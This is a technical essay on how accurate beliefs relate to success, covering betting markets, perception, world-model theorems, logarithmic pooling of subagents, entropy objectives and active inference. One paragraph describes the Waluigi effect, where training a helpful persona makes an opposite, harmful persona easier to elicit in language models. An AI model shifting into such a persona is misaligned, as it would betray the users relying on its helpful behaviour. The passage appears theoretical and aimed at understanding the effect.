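The best mix of seeds doesn't always match the chances of each kind of year. Suppose that 90% of dormant seeds survive any year, while each germinating seed leaves four offspring in a good year and none in a bad one. If 70% of years are good, growth is highest when about 61% of the seeds germinate. If germinating seeds leave only two offspring in a good year, the best proportion is about 45%. The chance of a good year is the same in both cases, so the proportion can't be read simply as the plant's credence in a good year.

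Olivier Rivoire and Stanislas Leibler show in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) that a cue can add more to a population's growth than its mutual information with the environment when randomness affects individuals separately. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely and a cue is right 90% of the time. If all the seeds receive the same signal, the best response to it adds 0.368 to growth, which equals the mutual information. If each seed reads the soil for itself, with independent errors, about 90% of the seeds will suit the conditions each year, and the gain in growth is 0.588. The population grows faster in the second case even though each seed is no more accurate.

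### Markets

A single bettor can exploit mistaken odds indefinitely if her own bets don't move them, but in a market they do. Suppose several people bet all their money on the weather each day, dividing it among the possible outcomes in proportion to their credences. The money goes into a pool, and those who backed the actual weather share the whole pool in proportion to their stakes on it. The probabilities implied by the odds are the average of everyone's credences, weighted by wealth. Each day, a bettor's new share of the wealth is her old share times the credence she gave to what happened, divided by the sum of that product over all the bettors. This is Bayes's rule with shares of wealth in place of prior probabilities.

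Suppose two bettors start with equal wealth, one with a credence of 0.7 in rain and the other with 0.9. After 100 days, 70 of them wet, the second will have less than a millionth of the money. If nobody has a credence of 0.7, the money goes to the bettor whose credence is closest to 0.7 by relative entropy. If the only credences are 0.5 and 0.9, the bettor at 0.5 takes everything in the long run, so a bettor can survive without being accurate.

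The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that a similar result holds for traders who don't follow Kelly's rule, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley generalised it in 2006. Suppose that traders can buy claims on every possible course of events, and that each maximises expected utility from consumption with the same discount factor for the future. In equilibrium, a trader's marginal utility after a history of events h, multiplied by the discount factor and the probability she gave to h, is proportional to the price of a claim on h. All the traders face the same prices, so for any two traders i and j,

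uᵢ′(cᵢ)/uⱼ′(cⱼ) = k × Pⱼ(h)/Pᵢ(h),

where cᵢ is trader i's consumption, Pᵢ(h) is the probability she gave to h and k is a constant. If i has the true probabilities and j keeps making the same error, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. The economy's total output has an upper limit, so i's consumption can't grow forever and her marginal utility can't fall to zero. Trader j's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if his consumption dwindles to nothing.

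The traders' attitudes to risk affect how fast this happens but not who survives. The case of the cautious, overconfident bettor is consistent with this because she was betting at odds that stayed wrong. Once accurate traders hold most of the money, the odds imply a chance of rain close to 0.7. If she bets half as much as her credence of 0.9 would justify at those odds, she divides her money 80 to 20 and loses at a rate of about 0.028 a day, compared with 0.154 without her caution.

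Patience matters as well as accuracy. If the traders discount the future differently, the equation gains the factor (βⱼ/βᵢ)ᵗ, where the βs are their discount factors and t is the number of periods. An accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.90 loses out to a trader with a factor of 0.95 who thinks the chance of rain is 0.8. His greater patience gives him an advantage of 0.054 a period, and his error reduces it by only 0.028.

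Blume and Easley also showed that accurate traders can lose when markets are incomplete, which means that traders can't bet on everything that matters to them. In a simple example, two farmers can save grain as seed but can't trade with each other. Each harvest multiplies the seed by 1.21 or 0.81, with equal chances. Both farmers measure the utility of a year's consumption by its square root and discount the future by a factor of 0.9. The accurate farmer should save 81% of her grain every year. Her neighbour thinks the chance of a good harvest is 0.9, so he saves about 94%, and his stock grows by about 17% a year relative to hers. He ends up with nearly all the grain because his error makes him save more. If they could bet on the harvests, she would end up with nearly all of it.

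### Fitness and accurate perception

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues argue against the common assumption among vision scientists that natural selection makes perception more accurate. They compare two strategies in a game in which animals compete for territories and see a signal from each one. An animal using the "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state of each territory from its signal, then picks the territory whose most probable state has the highest fitness value. An animal using the "Fitness-only" strategy picks the territory with the highest expected fitness, averaged over all the states that could have caused the signal.

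Suppose a red signal means a 40% chance of a pool, worth 10 in fitness, and a 30% chance each of a dry bed and a flood, both worth nothing. A green signal means a 40% chance of a puddle, worth 5, and a 30% chance each of a stream and a spring, both worth 8. An agent using the Truth strategy compares the pool with the puddle and chooses red, which has an expected fitness of 4. An agent using the Fitness-only strategy chooses green, which has an expected fitness of 6.8.

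The Fitness-only strategy can never do worse in expectation, since it maximises expected fitness directly. Prakash and colleagues also put a number on how often it does strictly better. If an animal can distinguish |X| signals, the probability of this, taken over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, is at least

(|X| − 3)/(|X| − 1).

This is one third with 4 signals and 98% with 101. But natural selection doesn't draw fitness functions at random, so we can't infer from these figures how often real animals would gain.

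The theorem also doesn't show that inaccurate credences beat accurate ones. On seeing red, the animal's best credences under any strictly proper rule are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The Fitness-only strategy uses all three, while the Truth strategy loses because it acts only on its best guess, as if the pool were certain. If that certainty were a credence, it would earn an infinite log penalty 60% of the time.

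Selection may still not produce accurate agents. An animal could inherit a preference for green over red without representing pools, floods or their probabilities, and it would choose just as well as one that worked out the expected fitness each time. Prakash and colleagues take their result to support the view that perception is an interface that guides action and hides what the world is really like.

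### Serving more than one goal

A fixed preference for green is useful only while the animal's needs stay the same. Prakash and colleagues let fitness depend on the animal's state and activity, but hold both fixed when they compare the strategies. Marlene Berke and colleagues replied in 2022 that perception has to serve many goals and doesn't change much when an animal switches between them. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between perception tuned to fitness and perception that represents the world accurately disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

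A stream with four possible water levels illustrates why. An animal that can drink only at levels 2 and 3 needs just two percepts, one for the middle levels and one for the extremes. If it also crosses the stream, which is safe only at level 1, it has to tell level 1 from level 4. If it also fishes, which works only at levels 3 and 4, it has to tell level 2 from level 3, so it needs a different percept for each level. An animal that could retune its senses for each task could still manage with two percepts at a time. However many goals an animal has, it doesn't need to distinguish states that make no difference to any of them.

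Changing conditions could also favour accurate agents. Adriano Angelucci and colleagues argue in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that acquiring apparently useless information about a changing environment can increase an organism's fitness, at least up to a point.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about what artificial agents need to be competent at many goals. The term "world model" is ambiguous, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one. Richens, Abel and colleagues define a world model precisely, as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another.

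The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them don't change. The agent can see which state it is in and chooses its actions by a deterministic rule based on the history and its current goal. A goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a particular state, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

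The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.7 and the agent has to pull it ten times. With its first action, it commits itself either to opening the door at most k times or to opening it more than k times. The chance of more than six openings is about 0.65, and the chance of more than seven is about 0.38. An optimal agent will therefore aim for more than k when k is 6 and for at most k when k is 7. By watching where it switches, an observer can estimate how reliable the lever is. In general, if the true probability is P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

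|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the lever, with n = 101, the error is at most about 0.065 if the agent is optimal, and at most about 0.092 if its chance of success is only guaranteed to be at least half the best possible.

These goals are in effect bets on how the environment will behave, so the theorem resembles the argument from unknown ticket prices. Agents with immediate goals face fewer such bets. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the next step, even an optimal policy may put no useful bound on any of the probabilities. For example, an agent can choose between two levers if it knows which is more reliable, but either lever's probability of working could still be anything from 0 to 1.

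Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those trained on longer records could achieve longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities was low and fell roughly as 1/√n.

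The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, then with n = 101 the permitted error is about 0.0045 even for an optimal agent. The recovered model could therefore give the outcome a probability of zero, in which case its expected log score would be minus infinity. The theorem concerns what an observer could work out from the agent's choices. As Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, or support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

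*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't fully observe their environment, provided that δ is less than one half. It also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. For example, an agent might prefer to bet that a lever will fail three times in a row rather than that it will work once, but prefer to bet that it will work once rather than that it will fail four times in a row. Such an agent behaves as if the lever works with a probability between about 0.28 and 0.32.

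Cifuentes finds his result for partly hidden environments somewhat counterintuitive, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In his proof, the agent has unlimited time, so it can reach its goals by moving at random after its first choice. It needs to know the probabilities only to make that first choice. He notes that the result might fail if speed also mattered. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment.

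### Accuracy and success in a simulated cave

All these theorems describe ideal or guaranteed performance. *When the (Bayesian) Ideal Is Not Ideal* (Dantas, 2023) instead measured how two programs performed in randomly generated caves. Each cave contained gold, pits and a monster called the Wumpus. Each program could detect a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the Wumpus, but some breezes and stenches were misleading. It earned 1,000 points for escaping with the gold and lost 1,000 if it died.

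The Bayesian agent had a credence about every room and updated by conditionalising. The other agent believed a proposition, disbelieved it or had no opinion, and it reasoned with nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions. Dantas ran up to 50,000 trials for each setting and measured epistemic value in two ways. Both measures subtract the amount of falsehood in an agent's beliefs from the amount of truth. The first, α, divides the result by roughly the sum of the two amounts, so an agent loses little by having no opinion. The second, β, divides it by the number of propositions at issue, so gaps in the agent's beliefs count against the agent.

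In the largest caves with few pits and mostly reliable signals, both agents averaged about 360 points. Under the Brier score, the Bayesian's epistemic value was about 917 by α and 852 by β, out of a maximum of roughly 1,000. The nonmonotonic agent scored about 857 and 495. The Bayesian's large epistemic advantage by β therefore brought it no practical benefit.

Accuracy helped more at a 30% rate of false breezes and stenches, where the Bayesian averaged 94 points and the nonmonotonic agent 78. At 50%, both averaged about 22, although the Bayesian was still far more accurate by either measure.

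When each room had more than a 35% chance of containing a pit, exploring became too dangerous and both agents knew little about the cave. The nonmonotonic agent then scored higher on measure α and the Bayesian scored higher on measure β, while their practical scores fell towards zero. Dantas prefers α, partly because it doesn't reward the Bayesian for beliefs that have no practical use. But that reason makes epistemic value depend on practical value, and someone who cares about truth for its own sake needn't accept it.

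The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agents' beliefs, because the agents also chose rooms differently. The Bayesian agent weighed the probabilities of death and gold, while the nonmonotonic agent gave fixed values to rooms it considered dangerous, promising or unknown. The Bayesian agent's computing time also grew exponentially with the size of the cave, while the nonmonotonic agent's grew only polynomially. If the scoring had deducted points for computing time, the more accurate agent could easily have done worse.

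### Accuracy as a means

Accuracy benefits these agents only by helping them get something else. Kelly's gambler has no reason to pay for a perfect forecast of a game that nobody takes bets on, but an agent that maximised its accuracy about sport would have a reason to.

The competent agent in Richens and colleagues' theorem needs the same probabilities to open a door as to keep it shut, so an observer who recovered those probabilities couldn't tell which it would try to do.

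## Treating log probability as an agent's utility

In the theory of Lee and colleagues, a competent agent's probability distribution P also determines its utilities, because the utility of an outcome o is log P(o). An observer who has recovered P therefore doesn't have to find out separately what the agent wants, as would otherwise be necessary. The agent's acts are random draws from P. The theory assumes finitely many outcomes, each with a positive probability. For a language model, the outcome is the next token, a word or part of a word.

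### From probabilities to utilities and back

Suppose an agent is about to eat, sleep or play, and its probabilities for the three are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its utilities are their logarithms, −0.511, −1.204 and −2.303. The softmax formula turns utilities back into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(o) = exp(U(o)) / Σ exp(U(o′)).

Applying the softmax function to the logarithms of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 returns those three probabilities. Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels. So every distribution has a matching utility function, unique up to an added constant, and every finite utility function has a matching distribution.

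Lee and colleagues use this correspondence to describe agents made of smaller agents, such as a person with separate drives to eat, sleep and play. They give each subagent i a weight βᵢ, with the weights summing to 1, then average the subagents' utilities and apply softmax. The result is the logarithmic pool,

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The main alternative is the linear pool, which averages the probabilities themselves. Each pool is a kind of best compromise. The logarithmic pool minimises the weighted sum of the relative entropies D(P‖Pᵢ), and the linear pool minimises the same sum with the two distributions in each term swapped.

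The pools differ most when one member all but rules something out. If there are two possible outcomes and two equally weighted subagents, and one subagent gives an outcome a probability of 0.0001 while the other gives it 0.5, the linear pool gives it 0.25 and the logarithmic pool gives it about 0.01. If any member gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero, the logarithmic pool does too. Lee and colleagues also prefer the logarithmic pool because it fits the design of most neural networks. The last layer of a typical network computes a total for each possible output and applies softmax to the totals, so if several components contribute to the totals, the network's output is a logarithmic pool of the components' outputs.

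### Who gains from joining

To decide whether a subagent benefits from joining a pool P, Lee and colleagues compare its expected utility when the pool determines what happens with its expected utility when its own distribution does. The difference is its welfare gap:

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o).

A subagent gains when the pool shifts probability towards outcomes that it already considers likely.

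With only two outcomes, the gap simplifies to (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)), where xᵢ is the subagent's probability for the first outcome and x is the pool's. Suppose two subagents with equal weights give the first outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. Their odds are 1.5 and 9, and the logarithmic pool takes their geometric mean, 3.67, which corresponds to a probability of 0.786. The first subagent's gap is 0.186 × log 1.5, or about +0.075. The second's is −0.114 × log 9, or about −0.25.

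Changing the weights would not help, since the pool's probability for each outcome always lies strictly between the two members' probabilities. If both members favour the same outcome, the more confident one loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose, because the pool gives each member's favoured outcome a lower probability than that member does. Lee and colleagues conclude that, with two outcomes, two subagents with different distributions cannot form a logarithmic pool in which one gains and the other does not lose.

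A linear pool can't achieve this with any number of outcomes. The welfare gap equals H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − D(P‖Pᵢ), so the weighted average of the gaps is the members' average entropy, minus the pool's entropy, minus an average of relative entropies, which are never negative. A mixture of different distributions has higher entropy than its members have on average, so the average gap is negative and at least one member loses. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to choosing a dictator by lottery, which is bad for anyone whose opponents may win.

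With three or more outcomes and a logarithmic pool, every subagent can gain. Suppose one subagent gives eating, sleeping and playing probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. The geometric means are 0.90, 0.04 and 0.04, which sum to 0.98. Dividing by 0.98 gives a pool of about (0.918, 0.041, 0.041), and each subagent gains about 0.016 in expected utility. Under the linear pool, (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), each loses about 0.042. The logarithmic pool works better here because the subagents disagree about what is second best. Each lowers the probability of the other's second choice, and normalising returns most of the lost probability to eating, which both like most.

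In the general construction, too, every subagent is nearly certain of a shared outcome, gives a small probability to a private one, and gives a far smaller probability to each of the others' private outcomes. Lee and colleagues show that such a group can benefit under any weights, provided that no member has all the weight. They also show that some groups can't benefit under any weights.

### Splitting an agent

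Any agent in this theory can be divided into as many different subagents as we like. An agent that assigns probability 0.7 to one of two outcomes is the equal-weight pool of two subagents that assign it 0.845 and 0.5, and also of two that assign it 0.9 and 0.377. Lee and colleagues welcome this as a way to represent a person's many overlapping desires, but it means that we learn nothing about an agent from the fact that it can be divided into subagents.

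It also makes the verdicts about welfare unstable. The subagent at 0.6 gained 0.075 by pooling with the one at 0.9, but it is the equal-weight pool of two subagents at 0.9 and 0.2. If we replace it with those two and split its weight equally between them, the overall pool is still 0.786, yet the new subagent at 0.9 has a gap of −0.25 and the one at 0.2 has a gap of −0.81. So a member gains while both of its parts lose. Lee and colleagues prove that a parent's gain need not pass to its parts. They present this as a fact about conflicting drives, but it is one only if something independent determines what the drives are. Otherwise, we can change who benefits by redrawing the boundaries between subagents, without changing anything the agent does.

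The same caution applies to their best-known application, the Waluigi effect. Users of language models have reported that training a model to have a good trait can make it easier to bring out the opposite trait. Lee and colleagues treat the helpful persona, "Luigi", as one member of a logarithmic pool. Suppose a developer increases Luigi's weight while the model's overall distribution stays almost the same. Unless other members that resemble Luigi lose weight, a "Waluigi", a member whose log probabilities tend to be high where Luigi's are low, must gain it. A second theorem shows that, to a first approximation, a small change of a given size in the model can reduce the probability of bad outcomes by more if the developer first brings out the Waluigi and then suppresses it than if she only reinforces Luigi.

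Lee and colleagues call this a theoretical baseline. They assume finitely many outcomes and small changes, and they don't claim to have found these components in any particular model. They describe "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names. The cancellation follows from the arithmetic of logarithms, so it would hold even if log probability were no agent's utility.

### Fixing the truth and fixing the utility

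The welfare results do depend on treating log probability as a utility, and this is where they differ from scoring rules. Strict propriety guarantees that a forecaster whose credence in rain is 0.6 expects a worse score if she reports 0.786. In this case she expects to lose 0.088, whereas the subagent at 0.6 gains 0.075 from the same move. If welfare meant expected accuracy judged by each member's own credences, nobody could gain by joining a pool, and Lee and colleagues' theorem about unanimous benefit would fail.

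A forecaster maximising the expected log score, Σ Q(o) log q(o), can vary only the report q. An agent whose utility is log P has a fixed P in place of q and looks for the best Q it can bring about. Strict propriety is a theorem about the choice of q, so it does not apply to this agent's problem.

In the second problem, the expected utility is the average of log P(o) weighted by Q. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the agent does best by making its most probable outcome certain. For the agent with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, acting according to its own distribution gives an expected utility of −0.898. Always eating gives −0.511, so by its own standard the agent should never sleep or play. Only an agent that gives every outcome the same probability has no reason to depart from its own distribution, and that agent is indifferent between all outcomes. A forecaster, however,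 may think three outcomes equally likely and still care a great deal which one occurs.

Lee and colleagues model behaviour as a draw from P, so their agent doesn't maximise the utility they give it. This mismatch would usually remain even if we allowed for the fact that real agents rarely have enough control to make anything certain. If the agent's hand slips one time in ten, for example, it should still try to eat every time. The best distribution it can reach would equal P only by coincidence.

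### Adding entropy

A better reply is to change what the agent maximises. If we add the entropy of Q to the expected utility, the objective becomes

Σ Q(o) log P(o) + H(Q) = −D(Q‖P).

This reaches its maximum, zero, when Q equals P. The table compares four ways the same agent could divide its time between eating, sleeping and playing.

| Distribution of outcomes | Expected utility | Entropy | Sum |
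|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | −0.898 | 0.898 | 0 |
| (0.783, 0.196, 0.022) | −0.685 | 0.594 | −0.091 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −1.339 | 1.099 | −0.240 |
| (1, 0, 0) | −0.511 | 0 | −0.511 |

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) treat the two versions as separate families in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*. An agent with an "evidence objective" maximises the expected log probability that a distribution of desired observations assigns to what happens. An agent with a "divergence objective" minimises the relative entropy between the distribution of observations it expects and the desired one. In a simulation where the desired distribution had peaks around 1 and 4, optimising the evidence objective concentrated the expected future in a spike at the higher peak, while optimising the divergence objective reproduced both peaks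 almost exactly.

The behaviour that Lee and colleagues describe therefore fits the divergence objective, but their welfare gap uses the evidence objective. If they included the entropy term in welfare, every member of a pool would be at its maximum of zero before joining, and would lose D(P‖Pᵢ) by joining any pool that differed from it. Including the term would explain sampling from P, but no pool could then benefit all its members.

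Adding entropy also assumes that the agent values variety for its own sake. An ordinary utility maximiser that likes tea and coffee equally doesn't care whether it gets tea, coffee or a coin toss between them. With the entropy term, the agent prefers the coin toss to either drink by log 2 (about 0.693). This violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, under which an agent indifferent between two outcomes should also be indifferent between either outcome and a gamble on both. No utility function over drinks can represent the agent's preference, because the extra value comes from the gamble itself.

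The preference is even stranger for bad outcomes. The agent with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 likes playing least. If it could rule out playing and keep the ratio between eating and sleeping, its total would fall from 0 to −0.105. It would therefore turn down a chance to avoid the outcome it likes least, even if avoiding it took no effort. This may be tolerable for play, but an agent that gives a 1% probability to breaking its leg would have a reason to keep the risk at 1%.

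Some researchers treat the entropy term as part of pursuing a goal. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) presents the entropy of an agent's future inputs as an inherent part of the objective rather than an addition to encourage exploration. Millidge and colleagues use the divergence objective to explain why people, given one option that wins 90% of the time and another that wins 10%, often choose the worse one about 10% of the time. They then win 82% of the time, compared with 90% if they always chose the better one. Millidge and colleagues suggest that this wider sampling could make up for these lost wins in environments that change or have more to discover.

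That is a sensible defence of exploration, but it doesn't show that people are matching a distribution of desires. If a person wants to win with probability 0.99, she gets closest to that by always choosing the better option. She would choose the worse one 10% of the time only if she wanted to win 82% of the time. The explanation is more natural if her desired distribution is over the options themselves and happens to equal their chances of winning, but then we need to know why she would want that.

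A defender could also question the axiom, on the grounds that maximising expected utility is only one decision rule among many. Ortega et al. (2015) describe a general class of decision problems in which familiar rules, such as maximising expected utility or guarding against the worst case, are limiting cases. But a wider class of agents doesn't give any particular agent a reason to value randomness. An agent that wanted food would presumably give up the entropy for a more reliable supply.

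The entropy term does solve another problem, which is that the agent's preferences depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose we divide eating into morning and afternoon meals, each with a probability of 0.3. The utility of either is log 0.3, the same as for sleeping, so the agent no longer prefers eating to sleeping. If we divide eating into three meals, each with a probability of 0.2, the agent would rather sleep. With the entropy term, the extra detail makes no difference. An agent that always eats, half the time in the morning and half in the afternoon, now has an expected utility of −1.204 and an entropy of 0.693, which add up to −0.511, as before. Relative entropy is therefore a more stable goal than log probability alone, even though it isn't an expected utility.

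### The missing scale

Ordinary utilities have no fixed unit. Doubling all of an agent's utilities doesn't change how it ranks lotteries, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem determines utilities only up to an added constant and a positive multiple. Adding a constant to the utilities doesn't change their softmax probabilities, but multiplying them generally does. If the probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), doubling the utilities squares each probability before rescaling, which gives (0.783, 0.196, 0.022). In the theory of Lee and colleagues, these two descriptions of the same preferences therefore correspond to different agents.

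The choice of scale can reverse their results. Suppose we halve the utilities of the two subagents that each gained 0.016 by pooling. Neither would choose differently between any two lotteries, but their distributions become roughly (0.691, 0.206, 0.103) and (0.691, 0.103, 0.206), their equal-weight pool becomes (0.703, 0.148, 0.148), and each now loses about 0.016 by pooling. Because the distributions are flatter, the pool gives eating only slightly more probability than each subagent did, which no longer makes up for the extra weight on that subagent's least favourite outcome. If utility has no natural unit, there is no fact about whether these two subagents benefit from pooling.

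Pooling makes matters worse when subagents' utility scales differ, because doubling one subagent's utilities has the same effect on the average as doubling its weight. Economists who add up people's utilities also need a way to compare one person's unit with another's. Lee and colleagues cite that tradition in support of a weighted sum. The log score does supply a common unit, but it allows welfare to be compared across subagents only if log probability measures welfare.

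The most promising reply is that the scale describes behaviour. An agent that samples from (0.783, 0.196, 0.022) eats observably more often than one that samples from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If an agent chooses Q to maximise its expected utility plus λ times the entropy of Q, the best Q is proportional to P raised to the power 1/λ. This Q equals P when λ = 1, is the sharper distribution when λ = ½, and approaches always eating as λ shrinks towards zero. Doubling the utilities therefore has the same effect on behaviour as halving λ.

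This gives the scale a meaning for an agent that trades utility against entropy. For an agent that only maximises expected utility, λ is zero and the scale still has no meaning. Lee and colleagues could fix the scale by appealing to how developers train networks, but that would settle the unit of the network's outputs, not the strength of its preferences among them.

### A form that fits any utility

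The correspondence between utilities and probabilities is also too easy to establish. The forecaster with the umbrella values her four outcomes at 10, 8, 7 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.844 for a dry walk with empty hands, 0.114 for carrying the umbrella under a clear sky, 0.042 for carrying it through rain, and 0.00004 for getting soaked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probabilities would be 0.342, 0.280, 0.253 and 0.126. Either distribution leads her to take the umbrella when her credence in rain is 0.7, but neither is a forecast. Both make a dry walk with empty hands the most probable outcome, although she thinks it will probably rain.

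This is Levine's "goal distribution" again, and it would work equally well for a miser, a saint or someone who hates accuracy.

John Wentworth (2021) builds on the equivalence in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. He starts from the idea that optimising something means pushing it into a small set of states. Given a code that assigns short descriptions to some states and long descriptions to others, an optimiser changes the world so that, on average, the code describes it in fewer bits. In his example, a builder turns piles of lumber into a house, and the code suits a model in which there is probably a house.

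Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1/2 to a finished house, 1/4 to a bare frame, 1/8 to a pile of lumber and 1/8 to a heap of ashes. The descriptions take 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. If the builder has a 90% chance of finishing and otherwise leaves the lumber where it was, the expected length is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 bits. If she is certain to finish, the expected length is 1 bit. Each description's length is the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability under the model, so minimising the expected length is the same as maximising the expected log probability.

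Wentworth shows that a code exists for every utility function over finitely many states. He multiplies the utilities by any positive number, then adds the constant that makes their exponentials sum to 1. Each choice of multiplier gives its own model of the same preferences. He acknowledges this freedom, and it doesn't weaken his claim that two descriptions of an agent are interchangeable.

He also splits the expected length into the entropy of the world and its relative entropy from the model, and suggests reading the second part as a goal of making the world look like the model. This reading needs care, because shortening the expected description can take the world further from the model. When the builder has a 90% chance of finishing, the entropy is 0.469 bits and the relative entropy is 0.731 bits, which add up to an expected length of 1.2 bits. When she is certain to finish, the expected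 length falls to 1 bit, but all of it is relative entropy, because the model gives a finished house a probability of only one half.

Wentworth points out that the reading is exact if the entropy can't change, which he suggests may be the case in thermodynamics. Where it can change, he redescribes the situation to hold it fixed. Suppose someone chooses whether a coin or a die will determine a result. We can treat the coin toss and the die roll as both happening whatever she chooses, and include both in the state of the world. She then chooses only which one to copy. The total entropy is the same either way, and only the relative entropy depends on her choice.

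This doesn't justify sampling from the agent's own distribution. An agent with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 can either always eat or follow a random draw from that distribution. If we make the draw part of the world in both cases, and give its three results equal probability in the model, the relative entropy is 0.711 for always eating and 1.099 for following the draw, so the agent still does better by always eating. Wentworth's device preserves the choices of the original utility maximiser, as he intended, so it can't turn the agent into one that matches P.

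A defender of log utility can fairly say that expected utility theory is empty in the same way. It also fits both misers and saints, and economists get predictions from it only by adding assumptions about what people value. Lee and colleagues add such an assumption, that the same distribution defines an agent's utility and generates its behaviour. We could test this by measuring how often an agent does each thing, inferring its utilities, and then offering it a choice between outcome distributions. An agent that maximised expected log probability would choose the distribution that made its most frequent outcome even more frequent, while one that minimised relative entropy would choose the distribution closest to its existing habits. A defender of the theory needs to specify which choice it predicts.

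Wentworth also uses two distributions where Lee and colleagues use one. The first describes how the world will turn out and depends on what the optimiser does, and the second is the fixed model that defines the code. The builder needs both, as the hungry agent with an empty cupboard did, because she can't work out where to put the nails from a distribution that gives a finished house a probability of one half whatever she does. A language model choosing a token can seem not to need the first distribution, because choosing the token already produces the outcome.

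## Active inference and goals as predictions

Active inference comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston and others have proposed that the brain predicts its sensory input and works to reduce its prediction errors. Lee and colleagues used this theory as the model for their link between log probability and action. The theory begins with an account of perception, which is ordinary statistics.

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden states of the world and the observations they produce. For the forecaster, the hidden state is tomorrow's weather and the observation is her barometer reading. Her model gives a falling barometer a probability of 0.6.

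When she finds it falling, her surprise is −log 0.6, or 0.511. Surprise in this sense is the log penalty that a model earns for an observation. To calculate it exactly, an agent has to add up probabilities over every hidden state. That is easy with two kinds of weather, but no brain could do it for everything that might lie behind a glimpse of a street. A statistician in this position chooses beliefs q about the hidden states from a family that is easy to work with, and adjusts them to minimise the variational free energy,

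F = Σ q(s) log (q(s)/p(o, s)) = −log p(o) + D(q‖p(· | o)).

Relative entropy is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise. The two are equal only when q is the belief given by Bayes's rule. If the forecaster keeps her credence of 0.7 after seeing the barometer fall, her free energy is 0.665. If she moves to 0.9, it drops to 0.511, and no other credence would make it lower.

When the observation is a quantity, such as a temperature, and the model's errors follow a bell curve, surprise is half the squared gap between the prediction and the observation, multiplied by the precision (one divided by the variance), plus a constant. This is why neuroscientists often describe the brain as reducing prediction errors weighted by their precision.

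So far, as in the theorems about honest forecasting, the observation has been fixed and only the beliefs could change. An agent whose beliefs are already the best possible can reduce its surprise further only by acting to get a different observation. Suppose a lizard's model gives a 95% probability to feeling warm and 5% to feeling cold. If it feels cold, its surprise is 3.00. It could revise the model until cold was no longer surprising, or it could move into the sun and feel warm, which would cut its surprise to 0.05. Active inference explains action as the second of these options. The 95% then reflects what the lizard needs to stay alive, regardless of how often it has been warm.

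### Scoring a plan

An agent that is planning has to score observations it hasn't yet made. The usual score is expected free energy, which Friston, Rigoli and colleagues set out in *Active inference and epistemic value* (2015). It requires another distribution, C, which gives high probability to what the agent prefers. If Q contains the agent's predictions about what will happen under a plan π, the expected free energy of the plan is

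G(π) = E[log Q(s | π) − log C(o, s)],

where the expectation uses Q. Lower is better, and the agent typically chooses a plan by applying the softmax formula to −G.

If the agent's preferences concern only what it observes, C(o, s) is C(o) multiplied by the belief about s that the agent would hold after observing o. The score then splits into practical value and information gain:

G(π) = −E[log C(o)] − (expected information gain about s).

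The same quantity also splits into risk and ambiguity. Risk is D(Q(o | π)‖C(o)), the relative entropy between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is the entropy the observations would still have if the agent knew the hidden state.

Suppose a hungry agent faces a machine with two levers. One delivers food 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the agent has no idea which is which. It can press a lever at once, after which the machine locks, or it can first read a note that names the better lever. Its preference distribution assigns 0.9 to ending up with food and 0.1 to ending up without, and it cares about nothing else.

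| Plan | Chance of food | Expected log preference | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a lever at once | 0.5 | −1.204 | 0.193 | 1.011 |
| Read the note, then press the left lever regardless | 0.5 | −1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| Read the note, then follow it | 0.8 | −0.545 | 0.693 | −0.148 |

An agent that presses at once learns something about the lever from whether food comes out. For that plan, the risk of 0.511 and the ambiguity of 0.500 add up to the same total of 1.011.

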